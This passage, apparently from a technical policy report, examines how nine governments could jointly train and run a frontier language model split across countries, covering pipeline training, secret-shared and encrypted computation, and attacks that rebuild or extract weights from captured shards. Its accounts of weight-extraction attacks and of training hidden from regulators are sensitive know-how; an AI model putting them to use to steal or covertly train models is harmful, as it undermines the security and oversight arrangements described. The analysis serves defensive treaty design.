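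The partners can check that a disk holds no weights by filling it with their own random numbers and later asking for all of them back. Nobody can compress random numbers, so a disk that returns every one of them has no room left for weights. But this works only for disks that the host has declared, and a single undeclared disk could hold the whole model.

Preventing copies is more promising than proving their deletion. The partners could encrypt every checkpoint with a key that only six of the nine founders together can reconstruct, search everyone who leaves the building, and limit the building's outgoing connection. At 1 megabit per second, 2 TB would take about six months to leak out. These measures would have to be in place from the first day of training, and they would depend on guards and equipment in a building that the host's army can enter.

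The partners could also keep training the model after they split it, so that any hidden copy becomes outdated. A host with a hidden copy would still have a working model, though, and could train it further on its own chips.

If the model is split before training starts, each site can randomly initialize its own layers, train them and never send them anywhere. The US then never has New Zealand's layers, so New Zealand doesn't need proof that the US deleted them. New Zealand only has to guard those layers itself, including the old checkpoints. Long and colleagues' method of changing the shards also works during training and adds 1.6 percent to the training time.

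Training a model that is never whole at one site works only if the partners start from scratch. If they start from a company's existing model, the company has a complete copy of that model, which may account for most of the finished model's value.

### Full copies that rarely communicate

Most research on training across distant sites follows a different design, called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own portion of the text. After a set number of steps, the sites compare how far each weight has moved and average the changes:

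new weight = old weight + average of the changes at all sites

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and after 20 steps has reached 0.56 at site A and 0.52 at site B. The average change is 0.04, so both sites continue from 0.54. The full method also takes earlier rounds into account when it applies the average.

In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange their updates at every step, so exchanging them every 20 steps cuts the traffic to a twentieth. The sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how participants trained a 72-billion-weight model this way over the internet. According to Rahman, they compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and their machines spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The main drawback is that averaging many copies that have learned from different text and drifted apart wastes some of the computing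 power. This loss is modest with a few large sites, but Rahman estimates that it can consume most of the computing power when there are hundreds of small ones.

DiLoCo is unsuitable for governments that don't trust one another, because all nine founders would finish with a complete copy of the model. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, rules out such training for any model that participants must not be able to extract, because a single bad actor could take it.

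The method is still useful within one country. If Japan holds nine layers and has three data centers, each center can train a copy of those nine layers and average its changes with those of the other two. An army that seized all three centers would still have only nine layers.

### Two exabytes across each border

The alternative is to train the model as a pipeline, as Alice and Bob did. For every token of training text, activations cross each border in one direction and gradients of the same size cross back.

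Suppose the partners train a model of the same shape as the largest Llama on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each token has 16,384 activations of two bytes, and as many gradients. The traffic at one crossing is

16,384 × 2 bytes × 2 directions × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ bytes

or 2 exabytes, the contents of a million 2 TB disks. Spread over 100 days, this is 1.8 terabits per second, half in each direction. A nine-country pipeline has eight such crossings, each on its own link.

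Volunteers couldn't do this over home connections, because at 100 megabits per second in each direction, the traffic of one crossing would take about 2,500 years to send. Long (2025) recalls in *A Third Path* that a senior employee of a leading AI laboratory dismissed the idea because it would break "training physics." But data centers have much faster links. Three connections of 400 gigabits per second could carry the traffic of one crossing. The largest undersea cables carry more than 200 terabits per second, so the partners would need to rent less than 1 percent of one cable's capacity.

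Full-copy training would send much less data between sites. If the model learns from 16 million tokens at each step, the run has about 1.9 million steps. A site that sent all 405 billion weight changes every 20 steps, at two bytes each, would send about 76 petabytes over the whole run, a thirteenth of what the pipeline sends in one direction. With Covenant-72B's compression, it would send about half a petabyte. A company that trusts all of its own data centers therefore has little reason to choose a pipeline.

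Delay between sites slows training far less than it slows use of the model. The whole training text already exists, so the sites can send millions of tokens through the pipeline together and wait once per step. In this example a step takes about 4.6 seconds. A trip through all nine countries and back would add at most 0.7 seconds, or 15 percent, even if the sites sat idle while they waited.

Breakdowns are a bigger problem. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) points out that any slow participant can stall an ordinary pipeline. If a site in Germany fails and has to restart from an hour-old checkpoint, the other eight sites must go back to the same point, because their layers have since adapted to the German layers that were lost. Each country would need spare chips and frequent checkpoints, and all nine would have to save their checkpoints at the same training step.

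Some routine operations are also designed for a computer with access to the whole model. Engineers usually limit the size of each update by adding up the squares of all the gradients and scaling the update down if the total is too large. In a split model, each site can add up its own squares and share only the sum. This reveals almost nothing about the weights, but every site has to wait for all nine sums before it can finish the step.

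### Forty numbers instead of 4,096

Pluralis, the company where Long and colleagues work, wants volunteers to train models over home connections, so it had to reduce the traffic. Standard compression works badly between layers because each layer passes the resulting errors on to the next. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried compressing the traffic about 100-fold with three common methods, including rounding the numbers and keeping only the largest ones. The model failed to learn properly with all three.

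Ramasinghe and colleagues' own method changes the model so that sites have less to send. In a language model, each layer adds its results to the list of numbers it receives. Suppose the list has three numbers, and the layers may add only multiples of the pattern (1, 2, 2). If one layer adds the pattern three times and the next subtracts it once, the list has changed by (2, 4, 4). The sender transmits only the number 2, and the receiver can work out the rest exactly. The researchers allowed 40 patterns in lists of 4,096 numbers, so the sites send 40 numbers per token, about a hundredth as many.

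The list also contains the numbers that represented the token at the start, and these don't follow the patterns. Every site therefore keeps a fixed table of them. The sender subtracts the token's entry and the receiver adds it back:

sent = (X − T) U

recovered X = sent × Uᵀ + T

Here X is the list of activations, T is the starting entry (including numbers that mark the token's position), U contains the 40 patterns, and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The patterns are at right angles and have length one, so the compression loses no information. The gradients travel back in the same compressed form.

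With this compression method, a 2-billion-weight model trained at 592 tokens per second over links of 80 megabits per second. Without compression it reached 36, and on data center links of 100 gigabits per second it reached 603. In another test, an 8-billion-weight model was split across four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with no two consecutive stages in the same region. It trained as fast as the same model in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

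A hundredfold compression would reduce the traffic at each crossing in the 30-trillion-token run from 1.8 terabits per second to 18 gigabits per second. Governments could afford the uncompressed traffic, so they would have to decide whether the saving is worth restricting what the layers can learn. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that the restriction does little harm, because the relevant weights in ordinary models drift toward a small number of patterns anyway, but their comparisons only cover models with up to 8 billion weights.

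The method also reduces privacy because even the middle sites must know which token they are processing to add the right entry back. If the partners kept this compression after deploying the model, all nine governments could read every question and answer.

### Node0 and Pluralis-8B

Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes Node0, the company's first public training run. More than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world, some on links as slow as 80 megabits per second, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. Compression reduced the activations for one passage of text from 566 megabits to 5, so sending them at 100 megabits per second takes 0.05 seconds instead of more than 5 seconds. Chips that held the same layers were supposed to average their updates, but machines dropped out so often that some averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

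Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that Node0 processed 36.6 billion tokens, or about five per weight. A common rule of thumb is 20 per weight, so the run tested the network of computers more than the quality of the model.

The next run, Pluralis-8B, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Pluralis ran the first and last of the model's seven stages, and up to about 60 volunteers at a time helped run the five in between. Volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional cluster training a similar model.

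The volunteer run finished with a loss of 2.41, so the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 9 percent on (geometric) average. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a centralized run on reliable machines, which lasted for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps and had a slightly lower loss. Both runs used the same compression, so the gap reflects the harm from unreliable volunteers but not any harm from compression. Governments with professional data centers should have fewer reliability problems.

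Distance mattered more than bandwidth. Volunteers with the shortest network delays processed 98 batches a minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. The distant volunteers also tended to have weaker chips, which explains part of the gap.

The run is less convincing as a test of keeping a model divided. *Agora* describes a system in which no single party ever possesses the full weights, and this was true of the volunteers. But Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages and saved the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps, or about 120 times, so it had everything it needed to assemble the model. Pluralis acknowledges that the run was not decentralized and depended on its own machines.

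A treaty organization could easily end up in the same position. Someone has to coordinate the run, replace failed machines and store backups, and the simplest way is to give one team access to every stage. Snewin mentions that engineers also want to collect the checkpoints so they can move them into ordinary software for testing and further training. To keep the model divided, the founders would have to store their checkpoints separately and test the model only through the pipeline.

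### How far this is from a frontier model

Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² calculations. The 30-trillion-token run would need about 7 × 10²⁵, or 2,400 times as many, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (2025). Pluralis' latest run, in September 2026, tested new software by training a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on only 62 billion tokens. Training Covenant-72B took roughly 15 times as much computing as Pluralis-8B, but every participant had a full copy of the model.

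Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* likewise estimates that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models. It distinguishes these projects from a company linking its own giant data centers over long distances. Nine governments with large data centers and rented cables would be more like the company, because they would have far more computing power than volunteer projects and far fewer machines to coordinate.

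Rahman estimates what a developer hiding from regulators could do in much worse conditions, with only small clusters, each equivalent to 16 H100 chips, and connections of 100 megabits per second. The cheapest plan for reaching GPT-5's amount of computing uses 2,880 clusters in pairs, with each pair sharing one copy of the model, and costs $2.3 billion in hardware. The clusters have so little memory that the model would be too small for the amount of training it gets. A well-proportioned model could match it with less than a third of the computing. Countries with large data centers wouldn't have this problem.

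Rahman also cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers, with a total power of 10 gigawatts, over 4,800 km of fiber. Long-distance training at frontier scale is therefore a serious engineering option, although nobody has publicly trained a frontier model as a pipeline across countries.

In one respect, larger models are easier to train this way. Doubling the length of the lists of activations that pass between layers doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the computing in each layer, so the links have more time to deliver each batch while the chips are busy. Avraham and colleagues expect this to outweigh the extra coordination that more stages require. The advantage is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their weights for each token but still send the full list of activations.

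### Learning from its own answers

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model has to write these attempts itself, so splitting it across sites again adds a network delay to every token.

Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to distribute than the first phase of training, which is right when each machine holds a complete copy of the model. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, ordinary Macs each received the newest weights, generated attempts at problems and sent them to a central cluster, which updated the model. The Macs never had to communicate with one another. The model's success rate on new problems rose from 29 to 63 percent. Partners who want to keep their model divided can't use this method,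 because it sends the complete weights to every machine that generates attempts.

The delays add up when each round of attempts depends on the previous update. Suppose the developers want 1,000 rounds, and the longest attempts in each round are 50,000 tokens long. The table uses the measured delays from the previous section and leaves out the time for scoring and updating.

| Sites | One round | 1,000 rounds |
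| --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 11 minutes | 8 days |
| Dublin, London, Amsterdam | 29 minutes | 20 days |
| Virginia, Dublin, Tokyo | 3 hours 27 minutes | 144 days |
| Nine founders | 5 hours | 210 days |

For the nine founders, this phase would take twice as long as the 100 days of training on text. Speculative decoding would shorten it, and so would starting new attempts before the old ones finish. The new attempts would then come from slightly outdated weights, which is usually tolerable for a few rounds but can make learning less stable if the weights become more outdated.

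The developers could also limit attempts to 5,000 tokens, which would cut the time for the nine founders to about three weeks. But the model would get little practice at long problems, where a powerful model may be most valuable. If the partners instead assembled the model at one site for this phase, that site would have a complete and nearly finished copy, and the other partners would again have to trust the host to delete the weights.

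## Computing on secret-shared weights

Anyone who seizes a site in a pipeline gets the real weights of its layers. Secure multiparty computation prevents this by having the sites run the model on secret shares of the weights, without ever assembling them. An occupier who takes one site learns nothing about any weight, even if the model is running at the time. However, the sites must exchange an enormous number of messages.

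Partners who trained their model as a pipeline could switch to this method without assembling the whole model at one site. Each site would split its own layers into shares, send the other sites their shares and delete the original layers. The other sites would have to trust that the originals had been deleted.

### Multiplying without seeing the numbers

Take the weight of 37 that two sites hold as 82 and 55, with arithmetic modulo 100. If the activation is 3, site A calculates 3 × 82 = 246, which leaves 46, and site B calculates 3 × 55 = 165, which leaves 65. The two results add up to 111, or 11, the same as 3 × 37 modulo 100. Whole matrices work the same way. If W = A + B, then

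xW = xA + xB

and each site can multiply by its own share.

But a site that sees both the activation 3 and the result 11 can work out the weight, because 37 is the only number from 0 to 99 that fits. In a real matrix with 8,000 incoming activations, each output depends on 8,000 unknown weights, and each token provides one equation per output. About 8,000 sufficiently different tokens, roughly a dozen pages of text, are enough to solve for the whole matrix. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes this attack. The fixed rule that follows the multiplication hides some of the results, but not reliably.

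The sites therefore have to share the activations as well. If site A holds x₁ and site B holds x₂, with x = x₁ + x₂, the product becomes

xW = x₁A + x₁B + x₂A + x₂B

Site A can calculate x₁A and site B can calculate x₂B, but each of the middle terms needs a number from both sites.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, u and v, and their product. The sites receive shares of all three in advance. They then reveal x − u and W − v to each other, which gives nothing away because u and v are random, and use the identity

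xW = (x − u)(W − v) + (x − u)v + u(W − v) + uv

Both sites know the first term. For the others, each site only has to multiply its own shares by known numbers. With u = 20 and v = 61, for example, the sites reveal 83 and 76. The four terms are 8, 63, 20 and 20, which add up to 111, or 11 again. The sites need a new u for every activation. If they reused one, the difference between the two revealed numbers would equal the difference between the two activations.

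### Why a simple rule takes many messages

Replacing negative numbers with zero is easy for a chip that has the whole number, but when the number is split into shares, neither site can determine from its own share whether the number is negative. Suppose 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, so that 98 means −2. A site that holds 60 can't determine whether the other holds 38, which makes −2, or 45, which makes 5.

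In the older approach, the sites convert the number into shares of its binary digits and compare those, exchanging messages as they go. A newer approach, function secret sharing, gives each site a key that encodes half of the rule. Each site applies its key to the same disguised number, and the two results add up to the correct answer. This takes fewer messages, but the keys are very large and can be used only once.

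Language models also use harder rules than this one. In each layer, attention has to find the largest of many scores, calculate exponentials and divide.

### What researchers have measured

Martic and colleagues' figure of more than 24 times the computation dates from 2018 and refers to a single multiplication. Researchers have since run whole language models on shares. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) split each weight into three random numbers and gave each of three parties two of them. Their system took 200 seconds to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026) found that unusually large activations slow the calculation because the sites must allow for a wider range of numbers. Controlling where these activations appear more than halved the time for a model of the same size. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li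 and Schmid (2026) used function secret sharing on fast graphics chips.

| Study | Model | Prompt, in tokens | Time for one pass | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 8 | 200 seconds | 1.8 GB of messages |
| Zhao and Fang | Llama2-7B | 512 | 194 seconds | 261 GB of messages |
| Zhao and Fang | Mixtral 8x7B | 512 | 668 seconds | 985 GB of messages |
| Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 10.6 seconds | 160 GB of keys, plus messages |

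The last result looks by far the best, but Ma and colleagues normally treat the weights as public and hide only the user's text, so partners who need to hide the weights might get slower results. Zhao and Fang's machines had a local link of 10 gigabytes per second, and Ma and colleagues' two chips sat side by side. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that most tests still use models no larger than BERT, an older language model. The version researchers usually test has 110 million weights, about 1/18,000 as many as a 2-trillion-weight model.

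Mixture-of-experts models lose much of their advantage. To hide which experts the router picked, the sites have to involve all of them in the calculation. For Kimi K2, that means 384 experts per layer instead of eight. The sites could reveal the choice instead, but that would leak some information about the text.

### Thousands of trips for one token

None of the times in the table include long-distance network delays. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) counted the messages that BERT needs and calculated how long a pass would take over different networks. With the older, digit-by-digit approach, one pass would take 5.2 seconds on a fast local network and 182 seconds on a network with a 70 ms round trip. The bandwidth was the same, so the extra time implies about 2,500 rounds in which the sites wait for each other's messages, or about 210 for each of BERT's 12 layers. With function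 secret sharing, the times were 1.3 and 33 seconds, which implies about 38 rounds per layer. Ma and colleagues' figures imply about 93 rounds per layer for a similar method, perhaps because they count rounds differently.

The number of rounds depends mostly on how many steps must run in sequence, and very little on the width of each layer. An 80-layer model should therefore need about as many rounds per layer as BERT. The table multiplies the number of rounds by each of two round-trip times, 15 ms (typical between neighboring countries in Western Europe) and 72 ms (between Virginia and Dublin). It leaves out computing time.

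| Method | Rounds per token | One token, neighbors | One token, Virginia–Dublin | 500 tokens, Virginia–Dublin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function secret sharing (Huang and colleagues) | 3,000 | 45 seconds | 3.6 minutes | 30 hours |
| Function secret sharing (Ma and colleagues) | 7,400 | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 days |
| Digit by digit (Huang and colleagues) | 16,800 | 4 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 days |

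With a third site in Tokyo, every round that involves all three would wait for the slowest pair, Dublin and Tokyo. One token would take between 12 minutes and an hour. The same three sites produce about four tokens per second if they instead divide the model by layers.

For governments, memory is a bigger problem than bandwidth. At 400 gigabits per second, sending even the 985 GB for Mixtral would take only 20 seconds. But shares typically take up eight bytes per weight, because they need room for large intermediate results. For a model with 2 trillion weights, each site would need 16 TB, or 56 of the 288 GB chips, compared with seven for the ordinary model.

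### Who could still assemble the model

The guarantee covers only groups smaller than the threshold. In Dong and colleagues' system, any two of the three parties can combine their shares to rebuild every weight, and the third can't prevent it.

Many of the faster systems also rely on a dealer, a separate party that prepares the triples or keys. The dealer never sees the weights, but in some systems it knows the random numbers that disguise them, and could recover the model by conspiring with either site. If the US and Japan ran such a system with Germany as the dealer, any two of the countries could steal the model, even though running it would require all three. The sites can instead prepare the triples jointly, but this takes considerably more work.

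Under a six-of-nine rule, Shamir's shares lie on a curve of degree five. Multiplying two such curves gives one of degree ten, which takes eleven points to determine, and there are only nine sites. Beaver triples avoid this problem because the sites never multiply two shares together, so six sites are enough if the triples are ready. Larger groups are also slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that going from two parties to five raised the time to run some very small networks from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

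Dong and colleagues assume that a dishonest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A government preparing to break a treaty might instead send false numbers to corrupt the answers or trick the other sites into revealing information. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system designed to withstand such cheating. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for larger groups, with communication that grows in proportion to the number of parties. It is intended for sites that are far apart, and it ran up to 18.9 times as fast as earlier systems with the same kind of protection.

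Some designs gain speed by giving up part of the guarantee. Nillion's *Fission* multiplies on shares but hands the nonlinear steps to separate computers that work on unencrypted numbers. If those computers could match a matrix's inputs with its outputs, they could solve for the weights. Shuffling the numbers or adding noise may not prevent this. The attack in *Hidden No More* got past several such defenses, although it recovered users' text rather than weights.

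### Calculating on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant messages because one site does the whole calculation on encrypted numbers. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, so the site must regularly run a compute-heavy procedure to remove it.

In most current systems, the user holds the key and the server has the weights in unencrypted form, as Huang and colleagues explain. This hides the user's question from the server but doesn't protect the model from the server's host. To protect the model, the partners would have to encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves. The host would do all the computation, and six of the nine founders would have to help decrypt each token. Encrypted weights look just like encrypted answers, so a dishonest host could submit the weights for decryption. To guard against this, the others could demand a mathematical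 proof of how the host arrived at each result, or repeat the calculation.

Distance hardly affects the speed of homomorphic encryption, but the computing is extremely slow. Huang and colleagues estimate 149 seconds for one pass through BERT, whether the user is nearby or overseas. *Cachemir* (Yu and Li, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. A single modern chip normally produces roughly 100 tokens per second with a model of that size, so encryption makes it about 10,000 times slower. Encrypting the weights as well would slow it further. Homomorphic encryption may still suit distant partners better in the long term, because chips keep getting faster while the delay on the cable between Dublin and Tokyo stays the same.

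### SLIP and the trusted machine

Microsoft's SLIP has much less overhead because it assumes that one of the two machines is trustworthy. *SLIP* (2024) describes the practical method, and Jain and colleagues supply the proofs. A company wants to run its model on a customer's device, called David, without letting the customer copy the model. The company's own secure server, called Charlie, does a small part of the work.

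SLIP also writes each matrix as a sum, but the parts aren't random. It uses singular value decomposition to break the matrix into components ranked by size. Charlie keeps the largest few, which contain most of what makes the model useful, and David gets the rest.

Suppose Charlie's share of the weight 37 is 30 and David's is 7, with all arithmetic modulo 100. To hide the activation 3, Charlie adds a random 50 and sends David 53. David returns 7 × 53 = 371, or 71. Charlie subtracts 7 × 50 = 350, or 50, which it has already calculated, to get 21. Adding its own 30 × 3 = 90 gives 111, or 11. Charlie then applies the nonlinear rule alone, without shares.

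Jain and colleagues prove that, however much computing power David has, he learns nothing from these messages beyond the model's input and output and the part he already has. They also give Charlie a quick random check that catches false results with near certainty. Their proofs assume that the split is "safe", which they define as helping David no more than ordinary questions to the model would. They don't prove that David's part is useless on its own.

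The main problem for governments is that Charlie has the complete model, because it needs David's weights as well as its own to prepare the numbers it subtracts. Microsoft can accept this because it owns both the model and the server that acts as Charlie. If the US played Charlie, it would hold the complete model, and the other eight founders would lose the protection that splitting the weights was meant to give them. Charlie also needs fresh random numbers for every token, and preparing them takes about as much multiplication as running David's part, so the method moves that work earlier without removing it.

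The founders could jointly take Charlie's role, using secret shares. David could then be any large data center, and the founders would do much less multiplication while the model was running. But they would also have to compute Charlie's nonlinear steps on shares, and those steps account for most of the communication rounds, so the wait for each token would hardly change.

### Questions worth the wait

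Secret-shared weights are most practical when the answer is short. The model reads a whole prompt in one pass, so the sites need about as many rounds for a two-page report as for a single sentence. Between Virginia and Dublin, a yes-or-no answer would take four to 20 minutes, plus computing time. Long documents are harder because the traffic grows faster than their length. When Zhao and Fang doubled a prompt from 512 to 1,024 tokens on GPT-2, a small older model, the traffic nearly tripled.

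The method also lets a government hide its prompts and the model's answers from its partners. The government could split its prompt into shares and put the answer together itself. It might, for example, ask whether a secret intelligence report is consistent with a treaty partner's declarations. But nobody could see whether a member was asking for help with a weapon unless the sites also ran a filter on the shares.

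Large batches make better use of the waiting time. Huang and colleagues calculated that processing 128 texts at once instead of one would raise BERT's output 51-fold with the digit-by-digit method over a fast long-distance link. The partners could sort thousands of documents overnight this way. Speculative decoding should also help. At 3.4 tokens per pass, it would cut the time the fastest method in the table takes to write 500 tokens from 30 hours to about nine, but the small model that drafts the tokens would have to see the text.

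The most important questions often need long reasoning. Generating a 50,000-token chain of reasoning with the model split between Virginia and Dublin would take between four months and nearly two years. A weaker, less sensitive model could write the reasoning instead, and the secret-shared model could check whether it is sound. The check would take one pass if the reasoning were short enough, but the stronger model would evaluate only ideas that the weaker one had produced.

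## Rebuilding the missing part by training

Computing on secret shares is too slow for most work, so partners who want a usable service have to keep real layers at each site. Anyone who captures some of those layers can attempt model completion, which means filling the gaps with random numbers and training the model until it works again. The captured shard is almost worthless if this costs nearly as much as training a new model, but if it costs 1 percent as much, the split may delay the occupier by only a few days.

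### Measuring the difficulty

Martic and colleagues defined completion hardness as the amount of retraining needed divided by the amount of original training. If the original model needed 100,000 training steps to reach its best performance and an occupier needs 40,000 to match it, the hardness is 0.4. The occupier may adjust the captured weights as well as the new ones.

An occupier may be content with a weaker model, so the definition also covers partial recovery. It sets a target between the loss of an untrained network and the lowest loss the original reached:

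target loss = α × best loss + (1 − α) × untrained loss

With α = 1 the target is full recovery, and with α = 0.5 it is halfway there. The hardness of reaching a target is

H(α) = min E[C′(α) / C(α)]

Here C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to reach the target, and C′(α) is the number retraining takes. E is the average over repeated runs, since training involves chance, and "min" means that the occupier uses the available retraining method that needs the fewest steps. Training a new model from scratch is always an option, so the hardness can't exceed 1.

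Both figures count the steps to the same target, so partial recovery can look harder than full recovery. Suppose the original model got 90 percent of the way in 60,000 steps and the repaired model gets there in 30,000. The hardness is then 0.5 for 90 percent recovery but only 0.4 for full recovery, even though the occupier reaches 90 percent sooner.

No experiment can measure the hardness directly, because it is the least training that any method would need, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Martic and colleagues tried four methods: retraining all the weights together, training only the new weights, giving the missing part extra layers, and starting the new weights from different kinds of random numbers. Their best result shows that rebuilding takes no more than a certain amount of training, and they thought that much faster methods probably exist. The partners need a guarantee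 that rebuilding takes at least a certain amount of training, and failed attempts to do it with less can't prove that.

### Resetting one part of a trained network

Martic and colleagues trained five kinds of network, replaced one part at a time with random numbers and measured how long the repair took. Two of the networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three are agents that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari video games, and IMPALA performs tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, DeepMind Lab.

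The table gives hardness as a percentage. Each range covers the parts that the researchers reset. The result for each part is the median of several runs with the best retraining method for that part.

| Network | Full recovery | Halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, past experience kept | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, past experience erased | 70–71% | 49–58% |
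| IMPALA | 39–51% | 28–62% |

Full recovery took about 40 percent as much training as the original in many settings. Partial recovery needed much less for the image networks, especially ResNet50, which got 90 percent of the way back with 2 to 15 percent of the original training. ResNet50 has skip connections, meaning each block adds to the numbers it receives, as the layers of a language model do. Martic and colleagues think this spreads what the network has learned over many layers, so losing one does less damage.

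The number of missing weights had surprisingly little effect on how much retraining was needed. In A3C, the first layer has less than 1 percent of the weights, yet replacing it took 66 percent of the original training. Replacing another layer, which has 93 percent of the weights, took only 33 percent. This is probably because every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so resetting the first layer makes the whole network's calculations wrong. A layer's position mattered much less in AlexNet and Rainbow.

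Agents were generally harder to repair than image classifiers. A classifier with a missing layer can still learn from the same photographs, but an agent has to produce its own training data by playing, and a damaged agent plays badly. The Rainbow agent stores its last million moves. When it kept this record from when it was still playing well, full recovery took 39 to 52 percent of the original training, compared with about 70 percent without it.

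### Where the 40 percent may come from

The figures for the image networks may depend more on the training schedule than on the missing layers. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the weights and switches to smaller ones at set times, and performance often improves sharply after each switch. For AlexNet, the first switch came after 60,000 batches of photographs in the original training but after 30,000 in the retraining. Whichever layer the researchers reset, the measured hardness of 90 percent recovery was 0.5, the same as the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000.

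The results for full recovery fit the same pattern. ResNet50's retraining reduced the adjustments for the last time after 20,000 batches. If the original network reached its best performance after, say, 57,000 of its 60,000 batches, and the repaired network matched it soon after that last reduction, the hardness would be about 0.35. Martic and colleagues measured almost exactly this value for every part. An occupier who reduced the adjustments earlier might have finished sooner.

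At least for image networks, this also weakens the evidence that the number of missing weights doesn't matter, because a fixed schedule could hide real differences between layers. The results for agents are more informative here, since their retraining used the same settings as the original training.

The experiments also removed only one layer or block at a time. A government in a plain nine-way split would lack eight-ninths of the model, and the 40 percent figure is a poor guide to how much training it would take to replace that much. The figure is more relevant to a large coalition that lacks one partner's layers.

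### Language models with layers missing

Experiments on language models are closer to the governments' problem, though most researchers ran them to make models smaller. They deleted layers, joined the remaining ones together and briefly retrained the result. An occupier with a model missing its middle layers could join and retrain the remaining ones in the same way.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, chose which layers to delete by measuring how similar the activations were before and after a block of layers. If a block barely changes the activations, deleting it should do little harm. For some models, they could delete up to half of the layers before scores on question-answering tests fell much. Each experiment, including retraining after the deletion, needed only one A100 chip.

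Later work found much greater damage when models had to write out a solution. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion weights and retrained the shortened models on answers written by the originals, also on a single chip. They also tested Minitron, a model whose developers had removed half the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama and trained the rest to imitate the full model, a method called distillation, on about 94 billion tokens.

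*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that lets customers run most of a model on their own machines but hides a few layers in secure hardware. A dishonest customer has the other layers and can send prompts, much like an occupier who recorded the service's prompts and answers before seizing a site. To attack, the customer puts random numbers in place of the hidden layers and trains the model on 51,000 prompts and answers.

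| Experiment | What was missing | Retraining | Performance kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gromov and colleagues | Up to half of the layers, chosen to do little harm | Brief, on one chip | Nearly all, on answering questions |
| Shrestha and colleagues, Llama | A quarter of the layers | Brief, on one chip | About 90% on multiple choice, 63% on written tasks |
| Shrestha and colleagues, Minitron | Half of the layers | 94 billion tokens, then a brief repair | 49% on school mathematics, 34% on programming |
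| Huang and colleagues, Llama 2 | The last of 80 layers | 51,000 examples | 78% over a range of tests |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 2 | The first two of 80 layers | 51,000 examples | 22% over the same tests |

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a higher score than the others. To solve a written problem, it has to get a long series of tokens right, and the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the series. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step that falls to about 37 percent.

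Removing layers also damaged more basic skills. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so mistakes could not come from errors partway through a long solution. Removing just one layer near the middle of Llama caused many mistakes. Removing certain layers also made models leave parentheses unclosed in programs. Removing other layers had almost no effect, and the positions of these layers differed from model to model.

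Training aimed at one skill partly restored it. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the shortened models on the original models' solutions to school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model then solved.

| Model | All layers | A quarter removed | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 89 | 2 | 65 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 79 | 1 | 52 |
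| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 46 | – | 11 |

These results may make rebuilding look harder than it would be for a government. Even Minitron's 94 billion training tokens are less than 1 percent of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train the full Llama model. The tested version of Minitron also lacks the further training in mathematics and programming that its developers later gave it. An occupier could fill the gaps with new layers instead of leaving the model shorter, and train it on trillions of tokens. Shrestha and colleagues don't regard their results as evidence that full recovery is impossible.

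### Early layers and late layers

Huang and colleagues found that the position of a gap can matter a lot. With the last layer of the largest Llama 2 hidden, the attack recovered 80 percent of the model's score on school mathematics and 59 percent on programming, but with the first two layers hidden, it recovered almost nothing on either. The 22 percent average in that case came mostly from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points. A model with all 80 layers replaced by random numbers and trained on the same data did just as well, so the 78 original layers gave the attacker no measurable advantage.

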